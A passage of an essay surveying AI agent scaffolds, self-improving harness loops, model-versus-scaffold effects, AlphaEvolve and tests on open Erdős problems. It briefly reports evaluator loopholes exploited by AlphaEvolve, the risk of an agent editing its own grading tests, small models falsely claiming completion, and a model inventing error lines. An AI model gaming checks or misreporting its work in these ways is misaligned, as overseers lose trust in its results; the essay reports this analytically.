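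Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0

where Δ_in is the change on the "held-in" tasks, whose records the model reads, and Δ_ho is the change on the "held-out" tasks, whose records it never sees. The system merges the edits that pass and starts again.

The experiments tested three models (MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5) on three benchmarks covering command-line tasks, software repair, and errands across simulated apps. The final scaffold beat the initial one on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Overall gains ranged from 3.5 to 40.6 percentage points, and the largest was GLM-5's rise from 44.4% to 85.0% on the app errands.

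GLM-5's final scaffold there consists of two instructions, to fetch every page of a list before changing anything and to distinguish tasks that need an answer from tasks that only need an action. In one payment task, the original agent had looked at only the first page of transactions and added an answer that nobody had asked for. GLM-5 could obviously fetch a second page, so this is a clear case of elicitation, although the system found the missing instructions by itself.

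The nine wins out of nine are less impressive than they look, because the held-out tasks aren't held out in the sense used here. The model never reads their records, but their scores determine which edits are kept. Rejecting every edit that lowers a score will nearly always lead to a higher final score.

An edit can also pass by luck. If an edit has no effect, each set's score will still stay level or rise on a rerun about half the time, so the edit passes on both sets about one time in four. The probability that at least one of ten such edits passes is then 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The system runs every task twice, which reduces the random variation but doesn't remove it. *SAGE* (2026) found that the usual acceptance test let through harmful edits with every model tested, and proposed a statistical test that can also return no decision.

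A gain of 40 points is too large to be luck, but GLM-5's held-out gain on software repair, from 48.5% to 50.0%, could easily be luck because it amounts to one more success in 66 attempts.

### Rewriting between tasks and during a task

Wang and colleagues did keep their test tasks separate. They divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, into 45 for revising the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the test tasks, the revised scaffolds averaged 63.2%, the same as the original. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the number of rounds for Opus didn't help.

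The models' edits were sensible instructions to produce the required files early, watch the time and copy fragile data before touching it. But these models had less to gain from such advice than the ones in *Self-Harness*, whose initial scores on a similar set of tasks were between 18.0% and 46.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, and that the remaining failures come from the model.

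The system could also revise the scaffold for one task at a time. On Terminal-Bench, these revisions mostly recorded facts about that task. After failures, for example, the system wrote down which version of a program to install or how a particular dataset was organized. Such notes don't help with other tasks, and often don't help with the same one, since a competent model can find the facts again on its next attempt. With five attempts and access to the tests, this method solved 85.6% of tasks, while simply revising the previous answer solved 87.1%. When GPT-5.4 had no access to the tests and relied on its own judgment, revising a shared scaffold lowered its score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

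The games gave a very different result. Here the agent could rewrite its scaffold at any point while playing, and each game started afresh. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the VISTA scaffold on the 25 public games with a limit of 2,000 actions:

| Model | Fixed scaffold | Agent revises its memory | Agent also writes skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
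| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1% | 25.9% | 38.2% |

Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 132 times. In the game tr87, Terra had to match small symbols but misjudged their size by eye. When it could only revise its memory, it finished one of the six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols cell by cell and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

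Each game seems to have been played once in each condition. Scores on a single game typically varied by nearly 19 points in Lehmann and Vahdati's repeated runs, so the results for individual games are unreliable. The averages are steadier, and the differences of 34 and 17 points between the first and last columns are too large to be due to chance. Terra's gain of 4.8 points from memory alone might be due to chance.

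Rewriting during a task had already appeared in software engineering. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) credits Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent to keep changing its own tools while it works.

### How the results fit together

A scaffold has to do different things in these experiments. When an agent is playing a single game, such as tr87, a tool for comparing symbols only has to work in that game, and the agent can tell within a few moves whether it does. The agent should therefore record facts specific to the game. A scaffold revised on five games and tested on twenty others needs changes that help in the unseen games, and the first five provide no direct information about those.

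The benefit of revising the scaffold also depends on whether the task leaves anything to discover. Revising it for a single task beat repeated attempts on the games but not on Terminal-Bench. The games have hidden rules that require new tools, while the command-line tasks rarely require anything the model can't do with a shell.

Lehmann and Vahdati's results don't support the idea that large edits explain the contrast between their 449-line revisions and *Self-Harness*, where each edit changes a few lines. Small edits are easier to test and less likely to break something, but in Lehmann and Vahdati's study the broad rewrites did slightly better, gaining 3.75 points on average while the contained ones lost 0.20, though the difference could be chance.

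The acceptance test has better evidence behind it. Lehmann and Vahdati cite SEAGym, a study in which one system completed 39 of 40 updates while its test score fell by 14.5 points. They also cite a system that limited the size of its edits, allowed for noise when accepting them, and improved on new tasks over 20 to 40 rounds. An acceptance test has limits, though, because a search can exhaust the tasks it uses for selection. In *DarwinX* (2026), the score on those tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the final scaffold solved only 68.3% of held-out tasks (28 of 41).

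Stricter tests can also throw away useful variants, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beneath the Surface*, an audit of four methods. In the same audit, the highest-scoring agent never produced the largest average improvement. These findings favour keeping an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

The number of rounds may matter more than anything else. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an eight-day run in which the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a version designed by people. The same benchmark was used to select the rewrites, so the increase is weak evidence of improvement on other tasks. At that acceptance rate, the chance that at least one of two proposals would be accepted is only about 14% (1 − (92/99)² = 0.136). If improvements to scaffolds are generally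 this rare, a study with two revisions and no option to reject them should find what Lehmann and Vahdati found.

The poor transfer in their study may not last, because running more rounds would take money but no new science. People would still choose the practice tasks and the checker, and those choices determine which improvements the loop can detect. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the grading code where the agent can't write to it, because an agent that can edit its own software could otherwise raise its score by editing the test.

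## How much of the adaptability comes from the model

Among the self-built scaffolds, the model made most of the difference, but Schema's tools added at least 34 points to models that already had a coding agent. To separate the effects of the model and the scaffold, an experimenter has to vary each while keeping the other fixed. If the effect of one depends on the other, statisticians call this an interaction.

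### When the effects add and when they multiply

The smallest such experiment has four cells. The earlier test in which agents wrote their own tools while playing ARC-AGI-3 games supplies a real one:

| Model | Fixed scaffold | Agent also writes skills and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 77.5% |

Terra's score rose from 21.1% to 38.2%, a gain of 17.1 points or a factor of 1.81. If the effects of model and scaffold added, Opus would also gain 17.1 points and reach 60.4%. If they multiplied, Opus's score would also rise by a factor of 1.81 and reach 78.4%. Opus scored 77.5%, so here the effects multiplied.

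Schema's gains look more additive than multiplicative. Opus 4.8 gained 40.7 points over the standard coding agent, and Claude Fable 5, which started 13 points higher, gained 40.5. But multiplying Fable's score by the same factor as Opus's would have taken it to 111%, so the 100% cap may be hiding a multiplicative effect.

The effects of the model and the scaffold multiply when success depends on both. If a model finds the right theory of a game with probability a, and the scaffold lets it apply that theory without error with probability b, it wins with probability ab, so raising b helps a model with a larger a more. The effects add when the scaffold fixes a fault that makes every model fail the same number of tasks. The gain from the scaffold can also shrink as models improve, if the scaffold does something that better models already do themselves.

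Whether a scaffold multiplies a model's ability or adds to it matters most for the weakest models. A model with almost no ability stays near zero if the scaffold multiplies, but it can improve if the scaffold adds. The claim that ordinary software makes an adaptable system out of a model without fluid intelligence is therefore true only if the scaffold adds.

### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a larger version of the experiment. The questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, take several steps of browsing, reading files and calculating. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (level 1) and 86 harder ones (level 2), with three attempts at each question, and registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

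One scaffold was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The planner-actor-rater scaffold splits the work among three roles, all played by the same model: one writes a plan, one carries it out with tools, and one decides whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without any tools, and a fresh call then follows it. These are the level 2 scores, leaving out runs that a fault in Anthropic's programming interface ended early:

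| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable of the three, depended on the scaffold most. Its 28-point gap is the largest for any single model. Moving from ReAct to planner-actor-rater raised Haiku's score by 19.3 points, or a factor of 1.61. Adding the same number of points to Opus's ReAct score would give 75.1%, and multiplying it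 by the same factor would give 90.1%. Opus scored 83.7% with planner-actor-rater, about halfway between the two.

However, Opus's gap falls from 28 points to 14 if the runs ended by the interface fault count as failures, since the fault affected almost only the two structured scaffolds. Excluding those runs may be too generous to these scaffolds, because the fault occurred when a model tried to fetch a web address that had dropped out of its context, which probably happened more often on long, difficult runs.

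ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so its scores reflect both the loop and the tools. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, and the level 2 gap between them was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, which is the pattern Starace had predicted. Gemini's gap of 11 points doesn't fit any simple rule about ability.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A planning step may help a model in that setting by giving it room to think that reasoning mode would otherwise provide. The structured scaffolds did help runs recover from tool errors. On level 2, runs that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer 57% of the time with planner-actor-rater, 51% with planner-then-executor and 38% with ReAct, even though ReAct made the most tool calls.

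With the scaffold fixed, the differences between models are larger. In planner-then-executor, Haiku scored 24.5% and Gemini 86.0%, a gap of 61.5 points. The scaffold also changes the ranking of models that are close in ability. Opus beat Gemini by 8.5 points in planner-actor-rater but lost by 3.6 in planner-then-executor.

### Whether the scaffold matters more than the model

Because of reversals like that one, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores for different models mean little unless the scaffolds used are disclosed. It also claims that, on long tasks and among top models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

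Much of their evidence is published gaps between one model's scores in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold, a range of 4.9 points. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%. On a smaller set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Adding one search tool to an otherwise identical scaffold raised scores by only about two points, but that was enough to reverse the order of two models.

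Such ranges are hard to compare because scaffolds have no natural population to sample from, and including a bad one makes the scaffold look more important. The 34-point gaps show that a poor scaffold can hide much of what a model can do, but they don't show that a good one creates ability. Improvements to a decent scaffold tend to be smaller. For example, one such improvement raised GPT-5.4's score on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

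Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to measure the two effects, by splitting the variance of the score B over a grid of models and scaffolds:

Var(B) = Var(model averages) + Var(scaffold averages) + interaction

In the four-cell table above, Terra averages 29.65% and Opus 60.4%, so the variance between models is (30.75 / 2)² = 236. The two scaffolds average 32.2% and 57.85%, so the variance between scaffolds is 164. The total variance is 419, which leaves 18 for the interaction between model and scaffold. The model accounts for 56% of the variance, the scaffold for 39% and the interaction for 4%, even though the two effects are almost perfectly multiplicative.

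The formula attributes 75% of the variance in Starace's level 2 table to the model and about 13% each to the scaffold and the interaction between the two. If only the strongest model from each company (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) is included, the model's share falls to 5%, because those three were close in ability, while the scaffold accounts for 62% and the interaction for 33%. This supports the claim in the narrow setting that Zhang and colleagues chose, but not very firmly, because counting Anthropic's faulty runs as failures raises the model's share among the three to 61%.

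More ambitiously, they treat an agent as a control system and count adaptation and error recovery as properties of the scaffold, since the model's memory and feedback all come through it. But the scaffold only delivers an error message, and the model has to work out how to respond. Haiku and Opus scored 58 points apart in the same planner-then-executor loop.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), more accurately describes performance as a property of the model and scaffold together. It also notes that developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the models. An elaborate scaffold adds less to models trained this way. In Rodionov's last comparison, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well with plain text notes as with a simulator and replay checks.

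### Very small models

Models at the other end of the range fit on a laptop. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models of one to nine billion parameters and compares it with three open-source rivals on tasks that require producing a file or a working program. On a scale from 0 to 1, a two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 with Mingbird and 0.271 with the best rival.

Most of the rival systems' failures came from stopping too early. Of their 54 runs with this model, 31 scored zero, and 53 stopped within two minutes although at least ninety minutes were available. Small models often report that they have finished when the required file doesn't exist. Mingbird checks for the files, runs any tests it finds, and makes the model continue if something is missing. On 18 tasks not used in its design, switching off five of its six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152.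 Putting the instruction in the task text instead did not make up the difference.

The engineers did supply knowledge, such as that a worker should confirm the file exists before stopping. This procedural knowledge, as Wang and Huang call it, is about how to work rather than the answer to any task, so it can carry over to tasks the engineers never saw. But the model still has to be able to write the file, so the gain comes mostly from eliciting abilities the model already has.

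The gain also shrinks with larger models. Averaged over four models of up to 35 billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.886 and the best rival 0.631. Mingbird's lead with the smallest model was at least 0.55, so its lead over that rival with the other three averaged at most about 0.16.

Wang and Huang tested their own system on Windows, against scaffolds designed for large cloud models and Unix-style command lines. On two of the tasks, the scorer used the same tests as Mingbird. The size of the advantage may therefore not hold elsewhere.

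Mingbird's simplifications sometimes backfire. To save space, it shows the smallest models only the last 2,500 characters of a command's output. In one test, this cut off the three error lines that the model had to report, and the model made up three plausible ones. It scored 0.35 with the trimming and 1.00 without it.

### Scaffolds that another model builds

A strong model can also write the scaffold for a weak one. In Qian, Zhao and colleagues' (2026) *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a builder model received 195 labelled examples from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which test whether a model can tell what the characters in a story believe, want or will do. The builder could write any software around a weaker target model, test it on the examples and revise it. The finished scaffold was then tested on about 3,900 questions, most of which the builder had never seen.

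The target was usually GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 48.8% without a scaffold. Over 57 runs with eleven builder configurations, the average rose by 27.5 points to 76.3%. The best run, with a scaffold built by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so on these tests a good scaffold raised the score more than a bigger model did. A scaffold that people had designed for this kind of question scored 93.9%.

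But GPT-5.4-mini may have contributed little to this. Qian and colleagues found that code or fixed rules in the scaffold answered 86% of the questions in the best run. In a run with a scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7, code or rules answered practically all of them and the score was 87.9%, so the target model contributed almost nothing to that result. On the BigToM benchmark, many answers depend on whether a character saw something change, and a program can often determine that from the text.

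By the definitions used so far, most of this is design-time knowledge. The builder worked out the structure of the questions, and the finished scaffold applies it without learning anything more. In Chollet's terms, the scaffold is a frozen skill program. The builder did adapt, however, when it turned a few examples into a program that works on thousands of new questions, much as a solver does with an ARC puzzle. That adaptability belongs to the builder and its coding tools, and it ends when the builder hands over the program.

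GPT-5.4-mini also built scaffolds for itself, which is the fairer test of what a weak model can gain from a loop. Its average rose from 48.8% to 68.1% over six runs, higher than GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. Most of the gain came from BigToM, where it rose from 50.3% to 98.1%. On MuMA-ToM, whose questions are the hardest to reduce to rules, it rose only from 46.9% to 47.4%. The weak model could use a regularity it found in the examples, but its scaffold barely helped when there was no simple regularity to find.

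When the same five builders wrote scaffolds for a stronger target, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average gain was 11.0 points, compared with 26.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Flash started at 76.1%, so a gain of 26.2 points would have put it at 102%. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, the scaffold made Flash worse, usually where it already did well. Qian and colleagues find that the gain grows with the room for improvement and conclude that scaffolds mostly recover ability the model already has. That relationship is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 98% can't gain 20 points. The conclusion also doesn't fit well with the runs in which code answered nearly everything, because there the scaffold replaced the model's ability instead of recovering it.

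### Testing whether models only recall

The dispute starts from the premise that the models have little fluid intelligence. *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this with chess, where the familiarity of a position can be estimated. It used 500 positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 that were reached by ten random moves from the start and aren't in the database, and 500 made by scattering ten pieces a side at random. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each had to name the best move. A chess engine then measured how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) the move lost, with an illegal move counting as 1,000.

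With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves in familiar chess positions lost 26 centipawns on average, about a quarter of the loss from random moves. In scattered positions, its legal moves were no better than random. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the loss on legal moves (relative to random play) fell by 70% in familiar positions but only 6% in scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that newer models mainly recall more.

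Pleiss and colleagues then let GPT-5 reason at moderate length. Its loss fell to 12 centipawns in familiar positions but was still 299 in the scattered ones, about three pawns per move. It also wrote five times as much reasoning in the scattered positions, nearly 17,000 tokens per move, and the relative improvement per token was 89% smaller. They infer that reasoning mostly helps the model find the right memory.

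That inference depends on whether gains are measured proportionally or absolutely. The reported percentages imply that reasoning cut the loss from about 51 to 12 centipawns in familiar positions, and from about 870 to 299 in scattered ones. The gain in scattered positions was proportionally smaller but much larger in absolute terms. Under the thinking-gain definition, which counts what a system gains by using its full computation, GPT-5 showed a good deal of fluid intelligence on the positions where recall was useless.

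The average of 299 may also be misleading. The standard deviation was 428, about what you would see if roughly 70% of the moves were sound and the rest scored close to the maximum penalty. A player with that pattern would be unreliable but would not be moving at random.

GPT-5 also had to read each position from a line of text and answer in one go, with no board, list of legal moves or code. It may have failed some positions because it lost track of the pieces. A short program that lists the legal moves would prevent illegal ones, and programs that search ahead have played chess well for decades. So the study is good evidence about single calls but little evidence about systems. It is also old for this field, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a later model.

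### Exploration as a learned skill

Some people suggest that exploration is itself a learned skill. Someone who is good at unfamiliar games presses each key once, changes one thing at a time, writes down what happened, and tests a theory before relying on it. These habits aren't specific to any one game, so a model trained on enough interactive tasks could store them in its weights like any other skill. A model with only crystallized intelligence could then use them to learn new games.

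If that is right, the line between the two kinds of intelligence is less useful than it looks. It would also explain why a scaffold can make up for habits a model lacks. Opus 4.7 lost the game ka59 by acting on a theory it had never tested, and Schema's replay check makes an agent test its theory every time. A company could instead train the next model to test its theories.

The scores in ARC-AGI-3's basic scaffold fit this suggestion without proving it. They rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, though the scaffold may have changed slightly in between. The models improved quickly, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether the gain came from practice on similar games or from a more general ability to reason. Researchers could test this with environments where the usual habits are harmful, such as games in which trying every key once ends the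 game for good. An agent that had only learned to explore would press the keys anyway, while one that reasoned about its situation might not.

### ARC-AGI-2 without an outer search

Models without an outer search have since passed the 72.9% that Land's system scored on ARC-AGI-2. They reached 84.6%, then 92.5%, and then 95.0% according to OpenAI's table. Newer models have raised the best single-model score by about 41 points since Land's result, twice the 20 points that his scaffold added to GPT-5.2.

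The scaffold mattered because, for a time, it reached scores that no model could reach alone. A scaffold's score can also help forecast what the next models will do without it, whether the gain came from elicitation or from the loop.

The later scores don't settle whether the models gained fluid intelligence. A company can run several lines of reasoning in parallel behind its interface and return the best, in which case the system still relies on search that outsiders can't see. Training on large numbers of similar puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation suspects has already happened, would also raise the score without making the model better at anything else.

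### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies combines a fixed scaffold, models that clearly differ in ability, and tasks that are new to all the models. Starace's comes closest, but GAIA's validation questions and answers are public, and one of its scaffolds had different tools.

A better experiment would start by freezing a simple, general scaffold with a full log of events, a place to write files, and the ability to run code. Someone else would then write the tasks, after every model's training data cutoff. Some tasks should not be games, and some should respond unpredictably, because replay checks and simulators work so well in deterministic games. Each model would attempt every task twice with the same budget, once in the scaffold and once in the simplest loop that passes observations back. Five models from one company would be best, because a scaffold that suits one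 company's models can work badly for another's.

The experimenters would also need a separate measure of each model's ability, such as its score on new puzzles in a single call, to plot against its score on the new tasks. If the scaffold supplies the adaptability, the weakest model should do nearly as well with it as the strongest. If the scaffold multiplies the model's own ability, the weakest model should stay near zero in both conditions, and the gap between the conditions should widen as the models improve. A narrowing gap would mean that the scaffold mainly does what better models can do without it.

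Testing five models on 55 tasks, with three runs in each of two conditions, would take 1,650 runs. At about $9 a run, roughly the cost per game in Lehmann and Vahdati's study of self-built scaffolds, they would cost about $15,000. Including a top model could cost far more. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $342 per game, and at that price its 330 runs alone would cost about $113,000.

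## How the loops fare outside puzzles

Most of the gains described so far came from puzzles and games. A puzzle has a cheap, fast and reliable checker, a failed attempt does no harm, and the goal never changes. Without a good checker, a loop can't tell which attempts to build on. If failures are expensive, it can't afford many of them. And if the goal changes, an attempt that passed the check last week may be useless now. Other kinds of work have these properties to very different degrees, as this rough classification shows:

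| Kind of work | What checks an attempt | Cost of a failed attempt | Does the goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles and small games | Worked examples or the game's response, almost at once | Computing time or a few extra moves | No |
| Finding a mathematical object | A program that scores the object, in seconds or hours | Computing time | No |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | A proof checker | Computing time | No |
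| Repairing software | Tests that cover part of what users want | Little before release, possibly a lot after | Sometimes |
| Developing a drug | Laboratory measurements first, patients years later | Money, time and possibly harm | Rarely |
| Research on an open question | Experts, after days of reading | Weeks of work | Often |
| Leading a project in a company | Colleagues and customers, over months | Money and trust | Constantly |

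### Where a program can score the answer

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, which applied program search to open problems instead of puzzles. Google DeepMind (2023) described FunSearch as a language model that proposes code, paired with an automatic evaluator that guards against wrong ideas.

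FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in n dimensions, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points form a line. Three points form a line here if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. The largest has four of the nine points in two dimensions and 20 of the 81 in four dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

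In FunSearch, people wrote a fixed program that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The model wrote only the short function that sets the priorities. A computer can quickly check the resulting set, so a bad function wastes only a little computing time. FunSearch could therefore use millions of samples from a small model.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, introduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), rewrites whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples from larger models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then prompts language models for changes, scores the results and builds on the best.

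One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was in multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

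Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. They usually had it write programs that search for solutions, instead of writing the solutions directly. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one slow call to the model could lead to millions of quick trials.

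The evaluator's scoring method made a large difference. In one problem, the aim is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, which gives no credit for near misses. AlphaEvolve also found loopholes in evaluators. For example, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive by testing only selected points, a function that dips below zero between them will pass.

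Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. In one experiment, it searched for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that satisfy a condition involving lines. Without hints, it found sets that left out on the order of q log q of the grid's q² points. The researchers then told it that leaving out far more, about q^1.5 points, was possible. It immediately started finding much better sets and eventually matched the known result. The hint included no method, only the information that the current answer was far from the best. Researchers working on an unsolved problem often don't have that information.

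Model quality mattered more on harder problems. On an easy one, a model that cost 15 to 30 times less per token needed about twice as many calls, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the Nikodym problem, the cheaper model couldn't find the most elaborate sets. This fits the earlier calculation about repeated attempts.

The mathematicians usually needed a few hours at most to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. So even in mathematics, part of the work is turning a problem into something a program can score.

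A checker doesn't have to be both fast and exact. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each evaluation takes about five hours on a graphics processor and may contain rounding errors, and a separate program then verifies the final result in exact arithmetic. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) uses a loop like AlphaEvolve's and matches or beats its reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

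Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that were already within reach, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### What more search bought on the Erdős problems

A general proof is harder to search for than a single object. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing such problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check every step, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

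Lean is about as reliable as a checker gets, but using it takes a lot of extra work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could just cite. Lean also doesn't show whether a correct intermediate step leads toward a proof, so a loop can verify its first ten steps and still be on a hopeless route.

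*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. All the models used the same scaffold, which had a command line, algebra software, persistent memory and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The paper also mentions an earlier test on other open conjectures, in which neither the library nor a more elaborate agent improved on a basic loop. On problems this hard, the model seems to matter far more than the scaffold.

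Astra's prices weren't public yet, so the software counted its spending at Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch later corrected for this and disallowed one solution that had cost $405. The accidental near-doubling of the budget had therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three.

The disallowed solution settled Erdős's problem 1, which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 are an example, because their 16 subsets have 16 different sums. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

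Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Together with the benchmark run, they produced these results:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra's 14 successes in these 192 attempts fell on only five problems, compared with the 13 or so expected if it had the same chance on every problem. Repeated attempts helped with problems 1, 548 and 571, which Astra solved on some attempts but not others. They were unnecessary for two other problems and useless for the remaining 56, where all 172 attempts failed. Astra's average chance on those 56 was therefore probably below 1.7% per attempt. At roughly $1,100 an attempt, each further solution would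 then cost more than $60,000, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

Separate attempts at the same problem sometimes produced different arguments. Bloom's first impression was that the six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contained three.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people and AI systems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra hadn't solved 12 of the 17 itself and had failed at least once on each of them, so its failures in September were a poor guide to what other systems would do weeks later. But the list leaves out failed attempts and the money spent, so it doesn't show whether better models or more search made the difference.

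### Where experts have to judge

Because no program can reliably score a research paper, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and rented graphics processors.

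The agents did all the engineering without help, reviewing the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. However, the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them after quick negative results, and settled for less ambitious claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and then tried no new ones, although it had 110 hours left.

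The agents did have a checker of sorts, a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper. It reviewed each draft by the conference's criteria and never accepted one in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again.

The feedback may have been too vague to guide a search, since it mixed serious objections with minor ones and nearly always ended in the same verdict. Or the model may have been unable to think of a new approach once its first ideas had failed, which would be a lack of fluid intelligence. Kirgis and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and call the missing ability creative problem solving, though some of them blame faulty reasoning or fixation on an early idea. Kirgis and colleagues also cite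 an Epoch AI test in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 trials, even with a scratchpad for lessons learned. A board game has a clear result, a fixed goal and no penalty for retrying, so these properties don't guarantee that a loop will learn.

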